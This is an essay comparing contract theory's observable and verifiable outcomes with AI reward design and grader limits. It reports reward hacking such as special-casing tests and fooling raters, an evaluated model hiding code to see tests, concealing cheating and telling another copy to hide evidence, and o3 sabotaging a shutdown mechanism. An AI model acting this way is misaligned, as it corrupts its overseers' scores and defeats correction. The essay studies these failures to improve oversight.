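# Observable and verifiable outcomes in contracts and in AI training

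## What the parties can see and what a court can check

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how people use agreements to get work done when their interests differ. Much of it rests on a distinction between what the parties to an agreement know and what they could prove. A fact is observable if the parties can see it. It is verifiable if a court or another enforcer can establish it at acceptable cost, so that an enforceable payment can depend on it. Much valuable work is observable but not verifiable. Developers who train AI systems face a similar problem, because they can often recognise bad behaviour but still cannot define a score that reliably identifies it.

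Suppose a firm pays a writer to produce a clear manual for one of its machines. The firm is the principal, who wants the work done, and the writer is the agent, who does it. When the manual arrives, both can tell whether a customer could follow it. If they go to court, a judge can establish the manual's length and delivery date, but has no good way to establish whether it is clear.

### Unobservable, observable, verifiable

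Some facts about the manual are unobservable, meaning that at least one party cannot see them. For example, the firm does not know whether the writer tried each instruction on the machine or guessed. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard, and *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* distinguishes it from cases where the parties cannot describe an action and verify it to a court. The hours the writer works at home are a borderline case, because the firm cannot see them unless she agrees to run software that logs her editing. Dimitri (2018), in *A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts*, points out that economists who speak of hidden effort usually mean that no monitoring device is available, and that an expensive enough device might reveal the effort even to a court.

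The manual's clarity is observable but unverifiable. Economists normally assume in such cases that the parties have the same information, so the firm and the writer would privately agree on how clear the manual is, whatever they might claim in public. The economists Bernheim and Whinston also class a university teacher's effort as observable but unverifiable, but Lind and Nyström (2007) dispute this in *“Observable” and “verifiable”*. They imagine a professor who hires two equally qualified teachers for the same course and concludes that one worked much harder, because she rewrote the syllabus and the handouts, while her colleague reused last year's material, took a multiple-choice exam from another university's website and drew complaints from students that he seemed unprepared. Most of that evidence could be shown to a judge, so the teacher's effort is more verifiable than the label suggests.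 The manual's clarity would also become more verifiable if the firm kept records of the customers who got stuck.

A court can verify length and delivery date, although even facts like these have borderline cases. If the contract requires forty pages and the last six are blank sheets headed "Notes", the judge has to decide whether those six count. Dimitri gives the example of a bet in which one person pays a euro if it rains tomorrow and the other pays a euro if it snows. The day is very humid, with no rain or snow, but one of them claims that it rained. A court then has to decide whether anything in the agreement applies.

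According to Kornhauser and MacLeod (2010), in *Contracts between Legal Persons*, a court in a contract dispute finds out what happened, interprets what the parties agreed, and imposes a remedy. A dispute over clarity raises difficulties at every stage. The judge must find out whether customers could follow the manual, and must decide what the parties meant by "clear", and clear to whom. If the firm is suing over a muddled manual, the standard remedy in common law countries is damages equal to what proper performance was worth to the firm, a private valuation that courts generally cannot observe. Dimitri adds that a court, unlike the parties, has to justify its verdict. A product manager who says that the manual reads badly may be right without being able to say why, but a judge cannot rule on that basis.

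Kornhauser and MacLeod treat perfectly verifiable and wholly unverifiable facts as idealised extremes, because courts can verify most facts at some cost and with some degree of accuracy.

A fact is contractible if the parties can make an enforceable payment depend on it. The fact must be verifiable, which is why Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call certain benefits "nonverifiable and hence noncontractible". The parties must also be able to describe the fact when they sign. In one of Grossman and Hart's examples, a publisher orders a number of copies from a printer under a contract with no provision for a further print run. The publisher later learns something that would make another run profitable, and by then both sides can describe the run exactly and agree terms for it. Similarly, the firm cannot list in advance every instruction in its manual that will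 confuse a customer. Once it has a draft, however, it can ask the writer to split step 14 in two, and a judge could check whether she did.

The parties can also write a condition into the contract that no court will be able to verify, such as "the manual shall be clear". Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, makes the same distinction between describing and verifying, and his account of patents involves both obstacles. A government that wanted to pay inventors prizes instead of granting them monopolies would have to describe in advance what makes an invention valuable, or trust a judge to value it afterwards. The judge might be incompetent, might not bother to become informed, or might collude with the inventor or the government. Tirole thinks this is presumably why the patent system has lasted, although economists have long known that it is inefficient.

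### Proof and denial

Unverifiability causes two separate problems. The first is the problem of proof, where the enforcer cannot establish the fact. In the manual case, the judge may never have seen the machine and may know nothing about the people who buy it. The second is the problem of denial, where a party who knows the fact denies it because they gain by doing so. The firm owes the writer a bonus only if the manual is clear, so the writer will call it clear whether or not it is, the firm will call it muddled, and neither statement will help the judge much.

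A party's incentive to lie and a judge's inability to check the outcome each do little damage alone. The firm would also save money by denying that the manual arrived on time, but the judge can check the delivery record. If neither side had anything to gain from lying, a judge who knew nothing about machines could ask them. The two problems need different remedies. An outside expert or a better definition of "clear" makes the outcome easier to prove. A payment scheme under which the firm saves nothing from a false verdict gives it less reason to lie, though the judge may know no more than before.

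Lind and Nyström, drawing on legal scholars, note that civil courts decide disputes over vague terms such as "best effort" and "reasonable care" by weighing one side's evidence against the other's. So a judge asked whether the manual is clear would probably reach a verdict. But if that verdict depends only slightly on the manual's actual clarity, it gives the writer little reason to write clearly.

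In an example from Tirole, a research unit tries to produce an invention for a client, and both can see afterwards whether it succeeded. Suppose the invention is worth 100 to the client and the contract sets a price of 80 if the client accepts it. The client refuses it, pretending that it is useless. The client still wants the invention, so the two sides bargain again, and if they split the gain equally, the client pays 50 instead of 80. If the contract price is below 50, the research unit has a reason to hand over something useless, wait for the client to reject it, and then bargain the price up to 50 with the real invention.

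The writer of the manual is in a weaker position than Tirole's researchers, because by the time the firm refuses to pay it already has what it wants. Suppose that a flat fee covers everything a court can check, and that the firm promises a further 500 if the manual is clear. Writing clearly costs the writer 300 in extra time. A clear manual is worth 900 more to the firm than a muddled one. If the promise held, the writer would gain 200 and the firm 400. They expect never to deal with each other again, and their payoffs, leaving out the flat fee, are these:

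- Firm, with a clear manual in hand: pay the bonus, 900 − 500 = 400; deny that the manual is clear, 900 − 0 = 900.
- Writer, expecting the denial: write clearly, 0 − 300 = −300; save the effort, 0 − 0 = 0.

The writer saves the effort, the firm gets a muddled manual, and the two lose a joint gain of 600. Raising the bonus does not help, because the firm saves the whole bonus by denying that it is owed. If the firm pays the 500 in advance, the writer is tempted to keep the money and skip the work. Repeated dealing can give the firm a reason to pay, because it would risk losing the writer's future work by cheating.

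Kornhauser and MacLeod use "anarchy" to mean a legal regime in which courts protect property but enforce no agreements. Under anarchy, a contract holds only if each side wants to keep it when the time comes. In the contract between the writer and the firm, a court can enforce the clauses on length and date, but the clause on clarity holds only if both sides still want to keep it.

The calculation assumes that both sides are self-interested and know it. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, consider this too pessimistic and assume instead that most people are inclined to be fair-minded and to act with integrity. Some firms would pay the 500. But Frydlinger and Hart also stress self-serving bias, which leads two parties to disagree about what is fair after the same events. A firm with 500 at stake may convince itself that the manual is unclear, and the writer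 then loses her bonus even though nobody knowingly lied.

### Where the assumption came from

The idea that both parties to a contract can know something no court knows took its familiar form in the mid-1980s. Grossman and Hart wanted to explain why one firm buys another. In their model, two managers sign a contract and then invest in the relationship, for instance by working to set up a well-run firm. Each manager sees what the other has done, but third parties such as courts cannot verify it. The resulting benefits are also private and do not appear in the firms' accounts, so the managers cannot write a contract that rewards the investment or shares out the benefit. Hart and Bengt Holmström made the point more generally in a 1987 survey of contract theory. As Lind and Nyström quote them, both parties may recognise that the buyer's benefit is high or the seller's cost is low, and the difficulty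 is conveying this to others. Hart and Holmström won the 2016 prize in economics for their work, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) gives the scientific background to the prize.

The best-known challenge to the assumption is Tirole's. He objects that theorists use "observable but nonverifiable" to mean more than it formally implies. They use it to mean that a court cannot see the fact, but also to assume that the parties have no scheme for getting the people who know the fact to reveal it. Yet a large body of theory shows that such schemes can usually reveal what several parties all know. The main exception is a fact that no longer affects anyone's future payoff, such as an employee's unmeasured past services to a company.

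Tirole then imagines a debate in which a defender of the assumption answers that these schemes often require a ban on later renegotiation, and that courts would not enforce the ban if both parties wanted a new deal. Lind and Nyström are also sceptical of the schemes, on practical grounds. A leading version requires both sides to agree on a list of feasible actions, and it requires a pause between events settling and anyone acting. A road-maintenance contractor has neither the list nor the pause, because he may find new damage any morning.

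Lind and Nyström themselves object to the assumption for a different reason. They think the parties mostly determine what is verifiable by choosing what records to keep. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats unverifiability as fixed. It is less of a problem for the weaker claim that the manual example depends on, which is that for some kinds of good work nobody has found evidence, or a reporting scheme, cheap enough to use. Economists still build on the assumption in this weaker sense. In Frydlinger and Hart's running example, a health authority hires a group of doctors to look after hospital patients. When fewer family doctors come in to help, the hospital doctors' workload rises. Both sides can see the strain, but in the model neither can prove its size.

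Contracts cope with such work in several ways, each with its own weakness:

- The firm can pay for a proxy, a verifiable measure that stands in for clarity, and keep the payment modest: Social Science Space gives the example of teachers, whose pay should not depend too heavily on test scores if schools also want them to develop pupils' creativity.
- It can pay a discretionary bonus on its own judgement, which *Complexity and Contract* (2000) describes as sometimes more informative than any explicit measure, and rely on the value of the continuing relationship to keep that judgement honest.
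- A firm with several writers can promise a fixed prize for the best manual, so that it owes the same sum whichever manual it praises.
- The parties can agree on an outside expert, or on written criteria that an outsider could apply.
- They can design a procedure under which the people who know the truth do best by reporting it, though Frydlinger and Hart observe that mechanisms of this type do not appear in practice.
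- They can write norms such as equity and loyalty into the contract as guiding principles, which is Frydlinger and Hart's own proposal.
- They can allocate ownership, which settles who decides when the contract is silent instead of paying for the outcome.

### The vocabulary of training

The AI systems that matter here are mostly language models, which are programs that generate text in response to a request. A model's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which its developers set by training it. Each answer is called a sample because its words are drawn partly at random, so the same request will usually produce a different answer the second time.

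In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a grader, which may be a program or another model, gives each sample a number called the reward. Software then adjusts the model's settings to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats over far more samples than people could read. The developer who sets the reward, here called the trainer, corresponds to the firm in the manual example, and the reward corresponds to pay.

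Trainers score a model's answers in different ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a limited set of answers, often by saying which of two is better. The trainer fits a separate reward model to those judgements to predict how people would judge answers they have not seen, then trains the main model using those predictions as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each answer directly, for example by running tests on code or by checking a mathematical answer against a known solution.

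If the task is to write the manual, a program can count the words and check that every button mentioned exists on the machine. A reward model can estimate whether readers would call the text clear. "Verifiable" in the name RLVR means that a program can compute the score, and has nothing to do with courts. The score may not capture what the trainer wanted. For example, code can pass every test the trainer wrote and still fail on a case the trainer forgot.

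## What people recognise and what a training reward can check

Suppose a trainer wants a language model to write the machine manual from the contract example. The trainer reads a draft and sees that no customer could follow it. That judgement affects the model only if the grader's score reflects it, because training adjusts the model only in response to that score. The grader has the same role as the court in the contract example, where the firm's judgement of the manual could affect an enforceable payment only if a court could confirm it.

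| In a contract | In training |
|---|---|
| Principal | Trainer |
| Agent | Model |
| Payment | Reward |
| Court | Grader |
| Observable: the parties can see it | People recognise it when they look at an answer |
| Verifiable: a court can establish it at acceptable cost | Checkable: a grader can compute it cheaply on every sample, and it stays accurate when training optimises a model against it |

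Courts rule on very few contracts because the prospect of a lawsuit is usually enough to make people honor them, whereas a grader has to score every sample, so the resources each judgment takes matter even more in training than in court.

### Contracts and rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared AI rewards with incomplete contracts, which don't specify what should happen in every circumstance. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program kept circling to hit the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that mismatches between the reward and what people want are routine and largely unavoidable. They conclude that designers should look for the best imperfect reward, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

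They set out the parallel causes in a table. People who draft contracts and people who design rewards both fail to think of every circumstance, and both limit the work they put into spelling things out. The row closest to the problem of the muddled manual pairs "non-contractibility" with "non-implementability". The first means that nobody can describe a variable or verify it to the enforcer, so no court could enforce a term that depends on it. They describe the second as "unsolved learning problems".

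The general comparison between contracts and rewards therefore comes from them, but they do not compare the grader to a court. The third party in their table completes an unfinished contract or reward. "Unsolved learning problems" is also a broader category than judgements that a grader cannot check. A trainer might have a program that checks mathematical proofs perfectly and still be unable to train a model to prove a famous conjecture, because every attempt scores zero. That model is like a writer who cannot write a clear manual, but the comparison with a court is about a judge who cannot tell whether a manual is clear.

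### What makes a judgement checkable

A judgement that people can make about an answer is checkable if it meets three requirements:

- People can express it in a form that a grader can use, such as a program, written criteria or a set of labelled examples.
- The grader can apply it to every sample at a tolerable cost.
- The scores stay accurate while training pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

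*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term RLVR, describes a function that gives a fixed reward if an answer passes its check and zero otherwise. "Verifiable" here means only that the check can be written down and is practical to run. After long training, a high score may no longer indicate good work.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand to train a simulated one-legged robot to do one. Their formula multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that rose with its height, and included smaller terms for the action of its motors and for sliding backwards. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one trained from human judgements.

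Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain how they turned those judgements into a reward. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. Software then fitted a reward model to the choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

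P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model gives to the two clips. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If clip 1 leads by one point it is about 73 per cent, and if clip 1 leads by two points it is about 88 per cent. The software looks for rewards that make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, so nobody has to define a backflip. After about 900 comparisons the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

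The person spent less than an hour on this, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Christiano and colleagues had ruled out having a person do all the grading, because some systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and the labour would cost too much. The reward model made it affordable to apply the person's judgement to everything the robot did.

It did not guarantee that the judgement stayed accurate. In a further test, the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, using a program that knew the true score in place of the person. On Pong, a video game based on table tennis, the trained player sometimes avoided losing points but did not score any, and the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned from early, clumsy play, and training then led the player into situations that the early clips did not cover. Christiano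 and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while training runs.

An accurate grader can still make errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, mostly in RLVR. They find that an error's effect depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can learn to trigger it.

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 or 0, but randomly passes a share p of bad answers and fails a share q of good ones. Good answers then earn 1 − q on average and bad ones earn p, so good answers have an advantage of 1 − p − q. In theory, training still moves towards good answers, though more slowly, as long as that advantage is positive. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which cuts the average advantage to 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose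 from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30 per cent, so the theory does not hold for every model.

Random error is a bigger problem for contracts than for training. If a court with the same error rates decided whether the writer earned her bonus of 500, writing clearly would raise her expected pay by 500 × (1 − p − q). Writing clearly costs her 300, so she would do so only if 1 − p − q were above 0.6. A model in training has no such cost, so even a small advantage in expected reward can be enough for training to favour clear writing.

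Grading errors that depend on some feature of the answer do far more damage, because training makes that feature more common. When researchers used a grader that wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", only 0.6 per cent of the model's answers were correct after training, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound grader.

### Hard cases

Suppose a trainer asks a model for a program that sorts any list, and tests the program on five lists. The model could write code that recognises those five lists and returns stored answers, which is known as special-casing. Anyone who read the code would see the fault in seconds. The tests take so little compute that the trainer can run them on every sample, but they check only whether the program gives the right output on those five lists, not whether it sorts any list. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026)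 calls such checks one-sided. A program that fails a test is probably wrong, but one that passes every test may still have a fault that the tests don't cover.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing training on an ordinary set of tests with training on a stricter set. Of the programs that earned a reward on the ordinary tests, 8.82 per cent failed the stricter ones. Close to half of those failures were wrong programs (95 per cent interval, about 36 to 61 per cent). The rest failed for other reasons, such as a defect in the stricter test or a timeout. But the model had not learned to exploit the gaps in the ordinary tests. They inflated its training reward by about 8 percentage points, while its accuracy on new problems was almost the same as with the stricter tests.

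A deliberate search finds more gaps in tests. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. They also describe behaviour close to special-casing in trained models. On up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks in a set of logic puzzles, one model listed the labels of individual examples instead of finding the rule behind them, as it should have.

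According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), RLVR avoids the risk of gaming that comes with learned graders, because a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. But even a perfect proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and Gupta and Joshi point out that this statement may not capture the problem someone meant to pose. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the more careful claim that verifiable rewards are hard to game when the measure equals the goal. The two differ when a model uses special-casing.

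Flattery is harder to detect with a program. Suppose a user asks for comments on a weak business plan and the model calls it brilliant. Someone who reads both the plan and the reply can see that the praise is undeserved. The trainer can write a rule against undeserved praise, but to apply it, a grader has to judge how much praise the plan deserves. That requires a reward model or another language model, which the trainer can run on every sample, though it takes more compute than a simple test.

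The main weakness of these graders is that they can become inaccurate when a model is optimised against them. *What Broke & Why* notes that flattery can raise the score given by a learned scorer, but not by a program that runs tests. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, give the example of a model that learns to write long answers because they score higher, even when they do not help the user. Gupta and Joshi cite a much cruder failure, in which language models acting as judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Human raters can also fall for flattery, and a reward model fitted to their choices will then reproduce the mistake.

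A model can also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, show a case where the model's working arrives at −11 but its final answer is 10, which is correct, so it earns the full reward. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model misreads the picture in a physics question about magnets but still picks the right option. Two south poles face each other, so the magnets repel, but the model takes one for a north pole and concludes that the magnets attract.

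The grader was right to reward this sample if only the answer matters, but wrong if the trainer wants sound reasoning, perhaps because a doctor will rely on it.

Jia and colleagues measured how often a model that answers questions about images gives correct answers that its working doesn't support. They took 500 questions from each of five benchmarks and had a second model judge whether the working supported the final answer. Training with RLVR raised the share of correct answers from 49.0 to 53.6 per cent, but the share that were both correct and supported rose only from 47.3 to 47.4 per cent. The share that were correct but unsupported therefore rose from 1.7 to 6.2 per cent.

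These figures depend on the second model's judgement, but they suggest that a trainer can specify this fault fairly well. The judge extracts the conclusion of the working and the final answer, then compares the two. It is harder to keep a check affordable, and accurate while a model trains against it. When Jia and colleagues added a judge that read each sample's working and scored its quality during training, the share of correct and supported answers rose to 52.3 per cent, but this meant paying for a second model to read every sample it scored. A cheaper model that scored individual steps helped at first, but it helped less as the trained model's behaviour changed, and the share ended at 46.8 per cent.

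### Scoring cheating that people have recognised

A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a judgement that an automatic score leaves out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, was estimating the model's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

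METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as any attempt to improve the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

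The estimate changed enormously depending on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval for that method is so wide. Counting the attempts as successes gave a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

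These scores came from an evaluation and were not used to train the model, but a training reward that gave full marks for the same attempts would have made cheating more likely. METR's researchers could decide how to count the cheating they recognised, whereas a trainer would need a grader that could detect cheating in every sample. Even METR's standard figure corrects only for the cheating that METR detected.

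### When people cannot recognise the fault

In the cases so far, someone who looked carefully would see the fault. If nobody would, the problem is closer to the writer's hidden effort than to the muddled manual. OpenAI's post on the backflip describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It fooled the people judging the video by placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A better way to express their judgement would not have helped, because the judgement was wrong. The researchers made the fault observable by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could estimate depth.

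Many faults lie between these extremes, because people could recognise them but only at great expense. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build this cost into a theoretical model of an economy in which AI systems do much of the work. They define two measures over all the tasks in the economy:

- Agent measurability, m_A, is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage. Catalini and colleagues interpret it as the share where people can measure and codify the task and its reward cheaply enough to automate it.
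- Human measurability, m_H, is the share of tasks whose outcome a person can verify for less than the verification budget, the most that anyone would pay for the check.

In their model, the cost of verification rises with the verifier's wage and with the time it takes to learn the outcome. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, but it may take years to learn that an investment in a new company was bad. Experience shortens the time an expert needs but raises the expert's wage, so using a more experienced verifier doesn't always cost less.

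Catalini and colleagues call the difference m_A − m_H the measurability gap. They also define a verifiable share, the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can do 70 cheaply and people can afford to verify 50, but only 40 tasks are on both lists. The measurability gap is 20 per cent (70 − 50), but AI can cheaply do 30 per cent of the tasks (70 − 40) without anyone being able to afford to verify them. The gap understates this share whenever people can afford to verify some tasks that AI cannot yet do cheaply.

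Catalini and colleagues worry mainly about work that AI can do but people lack the resources to check. Special-casing in a short program is a different problem, because a person can easily check the work but the reward does not measure what the person sees. Under Catalini and colleagues' definitions, once people turn a check into something measurable, such as a unit test, it counts as part of carrying out the task. Human verification covers whatever the existing tests miss.

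### Where the comparison breaks down

In the contract example, the firm saved 500 by calling a clear manual muddled. A trainer saves nothing by withholding a reward, because the reward is only a number that software uses to adjust the model. A trainer may spend less on graders to save money, but has no motive to deny that good work was good. Training therefore largely avoids the problem of denial but still has the problem of proof.

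The trainer also writes the grader and can replace it. Neither the firm nor the writer can improve the judge's understanding of manuals during a dispute, and they can change their contract only if both agree. A trainer who notices special-casing can add more tests right away. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair "planned renegotiation" of contracts with "planned iteration on rewards". Iteration is much easier because nobody has to persuade or pay the model to accept the change. But the trainer still has to notice the fault, and a model released before then may do harm.

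The model also did not agree to any terms. Stańczak and colleagues, who describe an action and its reward as a contract, write that a model "implicitly either accepts or rejects" it, and they treat a failure to learn the desired behaviour as rejection. This is a loose sense of consent, because a trainer does not have to offer the model enough to attract it. The firm does have to attract the writer, who can turn down its offer and work for someone else.

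The overall level of the reward often has no effect. GRPO, a training method common in RLVR, takes several answers to the same request, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 therefore produce the same adjustment as rewards of 100, 100, 101 and 101, whereas a writer would care a great deal about being paid an extra 100.

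Unlike simple graders, courts also fill gaps in an agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid to carry boxes across a room and finds a vase in the way. Her contract does not mention the vase, but she walks around it because she expects that a court or her employer would treat breaking it as wrong, or that she would feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that robust alignment will require AI systems that can work out what a community would condemn, as the worker does.

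Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the objection that the comparison fails because contract theory deals with people who have interests of their own, whereas a trainer chooses what the model learns to pursue. They answer that the reward may differ from what the designer wants. A model trained on such a reward may do things that score well but harm the designer's interests. They call such a system "weakly strategic", and reserve "strongly strategic" for one that might rewrite its own reward or manipulate people to protect it.

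A model can act against the trainer's aim in this way without anything like a wish of its own. Catalini and colleagues describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs while it worked on mathematics problems. When it was instructed to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. They report that the researchers attributed the behaviour mainly to training that rewarded completing tasks, rather than to an instinct for self-preservation.

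This answer gives the agent a conflict of interest again, though the trainer still has no motive to deny good work. It also limits how much a trainer gains from being able to replace the grader. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour as well as cheating, and that in some of OpenAI's own incidents the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI could still see and catch such faults. It says it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer of them, because training could have taught the models to avoid detection.

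## Rewarding a measure that can be checked

If a firm cannot enforceably tie payment to clarity, it can pay for something a court can verify and hope that clarity follows. It might promise the writer a bonus if the manual passes a software readability test, which counts long words and long sentences. The writer can earn the bonus by writing more clearly, or by splitting up the sentences in a manual that customers still can't follow. In 1992 the economist George Baker worked out how large a bonus based on such a proxy should be.

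### Baker's model

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) restate the model simply in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. The work either succeeds (y = 1) or fails (y = 0), and success is worth 1 to the firm. A court cannot verify y but can verify the proxy, p, which is also either 1 or 0. The firm pays a bonus of β whenever p = 1. The worker chooses her effort, a, which equals the probability that the work succeeds. Effort costs her γa², so each further unit costs more than the last.

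The same effort gives a probability of μa that p = 1. The number μ changes from day to day. The worker learns it before she chooses her effort, but the firm never learns it. For the writer, μ is close to 1 on a day when clearer writing also improves the readability score. It is close to 0 on a day when the useful work is testing instructions on the machine, which doesn't change the score. It is well above 1 on a day when splitting a few sentences raises the score a lot. The average of μ is 1, so the proxy is right on average and wrong only on particular days.

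On any one day the worker expects a bonus of βμa and bears a cost of γa². An extra unit of effort earns her βμ and costs her 2γa, so she stops where these are equal:

a = βμ / 2γ.

The firm has to cover the cost of her effort and match the wage w that she could earn elsewhere, or she will not take the job. Its expected profit is therefore the average of a − γa², minus w. Since the average of μ is 1 and the average of μ² is 1 + var μ, this comes to

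profit = β/2γ − β²(1 + var μ)/4γ − w.

The gain from her effort grows in proportion to the bonus, but the cost of it grows with the square of the bonus, and faster when μ varies a lot. Profit is highest where a small increase in β adds as much to the gain as to the cost, which gives

β* = 1 / (1 + var μ).

If the proxy tracks success perfectly, var μ is 0 and the firm should pay a bonus equal to the full value of success, which is 1. The best bonus falls to 1/2 when var μ is 1 and to 1/4 when var μ is 3.

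Baker and colleagues draw their illustrations with γ = 3 and w = 0.02. With those values and var μ = 1, the profits are:

| Bonus on the proxy | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.020 |
| 0.25 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 |
| 0.75 | 0.011 |
| 1 | −0.020 |

If a court could verify success itself, the firm could pay for success directly and would make about 0.063. The best bonus on the proxy earns the firm roughly a third of that. A bonus of 1 earns the firm no more than hiring the worker and giving her no reason to work.

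Suppose that μ is practically 0 on half of the days and 2 on the other half, so its variance is 1. With a bonus of 1, the worker idles when μ is 0. When μ is 2, her effort is 1/3. Her work is then worth 1/3 on average but costs 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, which leaves no gain. With a bonus of 0.5, her effort on those days is 1/6, which is what the firm would choose if it could verify success. She idles on the other days whatever the bonus. If var μ is above 19/6, about 3.2, even the best bonus loses money and the firm should not hire her on these terms.

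The bonus in the model is small only because a large one would lead the worker to put in too much effort on the wrong days. Economists often explain weak incentives by the need to protect employees from risk, but the worker in this model does not mind risk.

Baker and colleagues open their paper with firms that got the results they rewarded, but through manipulation or deception. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992, after California officials prepared to close its repair business statewide. At Dun & Bradstreet, which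 sells credit reports, salespeople earned a commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. Salespeople overstated customers' past usage, which led customers to sue.

Baker and colleagues blame the choice of measure in these cases, not performance pay itself. A smaller bonus would have reduced the temptation. At Heinz, the all-or-nothing condition increased it, because a manager just short of last year's earnings could gain the whole bonus by delaying one invoice.

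### Tasks that compete for the same hours

The worker in Baker's model makes only one kind of effort. In a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount it, the best payment for a measurable task depends on how much effort it draws away from tasks that nobody can measure. Sometimes the best payment is zero, so a school may do better to pay its teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to test scores.

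This depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if effort on one makes the other easier. Polishing sentences and testing instructions are substitutes if the writer has a fixed number of hours. They are complements if testing an instruction also shows her how to shorten it, and a strong bonus for short sentences may then improve both.

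Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent gives each quality a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the quality's reward under the evaluation, w is its true value to the principal, and λ is the share of behaviour that the evaluation drives. A quality outside the evaluation has no reward, so its weight is only (1 − λ)w.

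If two qualities have equal value, w = 1, the measured one earns a reward of 1, and λ = 0.5, then their weights are 1 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, an agent with ten hours spends eight on the measured quality and two on the other, although five on each would be best. Raising the reward to 3 changes the split to about 9.4 and 0.6 hours.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and not a bug that developers can correct. But in their model, a reward of 0 restores the ideal split of effort, because total effort is fixed and the agent already cares about the principal's aims to the extent of 1 − λ. Weak incentives therefore do no harm in their model. This leaves out the main reason for rewarding anyone, since a writer without a bonus may work less and reinforcement learning without a reward teaches an AI system nothing.

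They also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools, because every pair of tools that interact adds a new quality to evaluate. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 32 qualities and 20 tools create at least 115. A developer who can run two checks per tool would cover at most about 60 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and 35 per cent with 20. This count doesn't measure how much each quality matters, and the paper includes no experiment to test its proofs.

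### Turning down the reward in training

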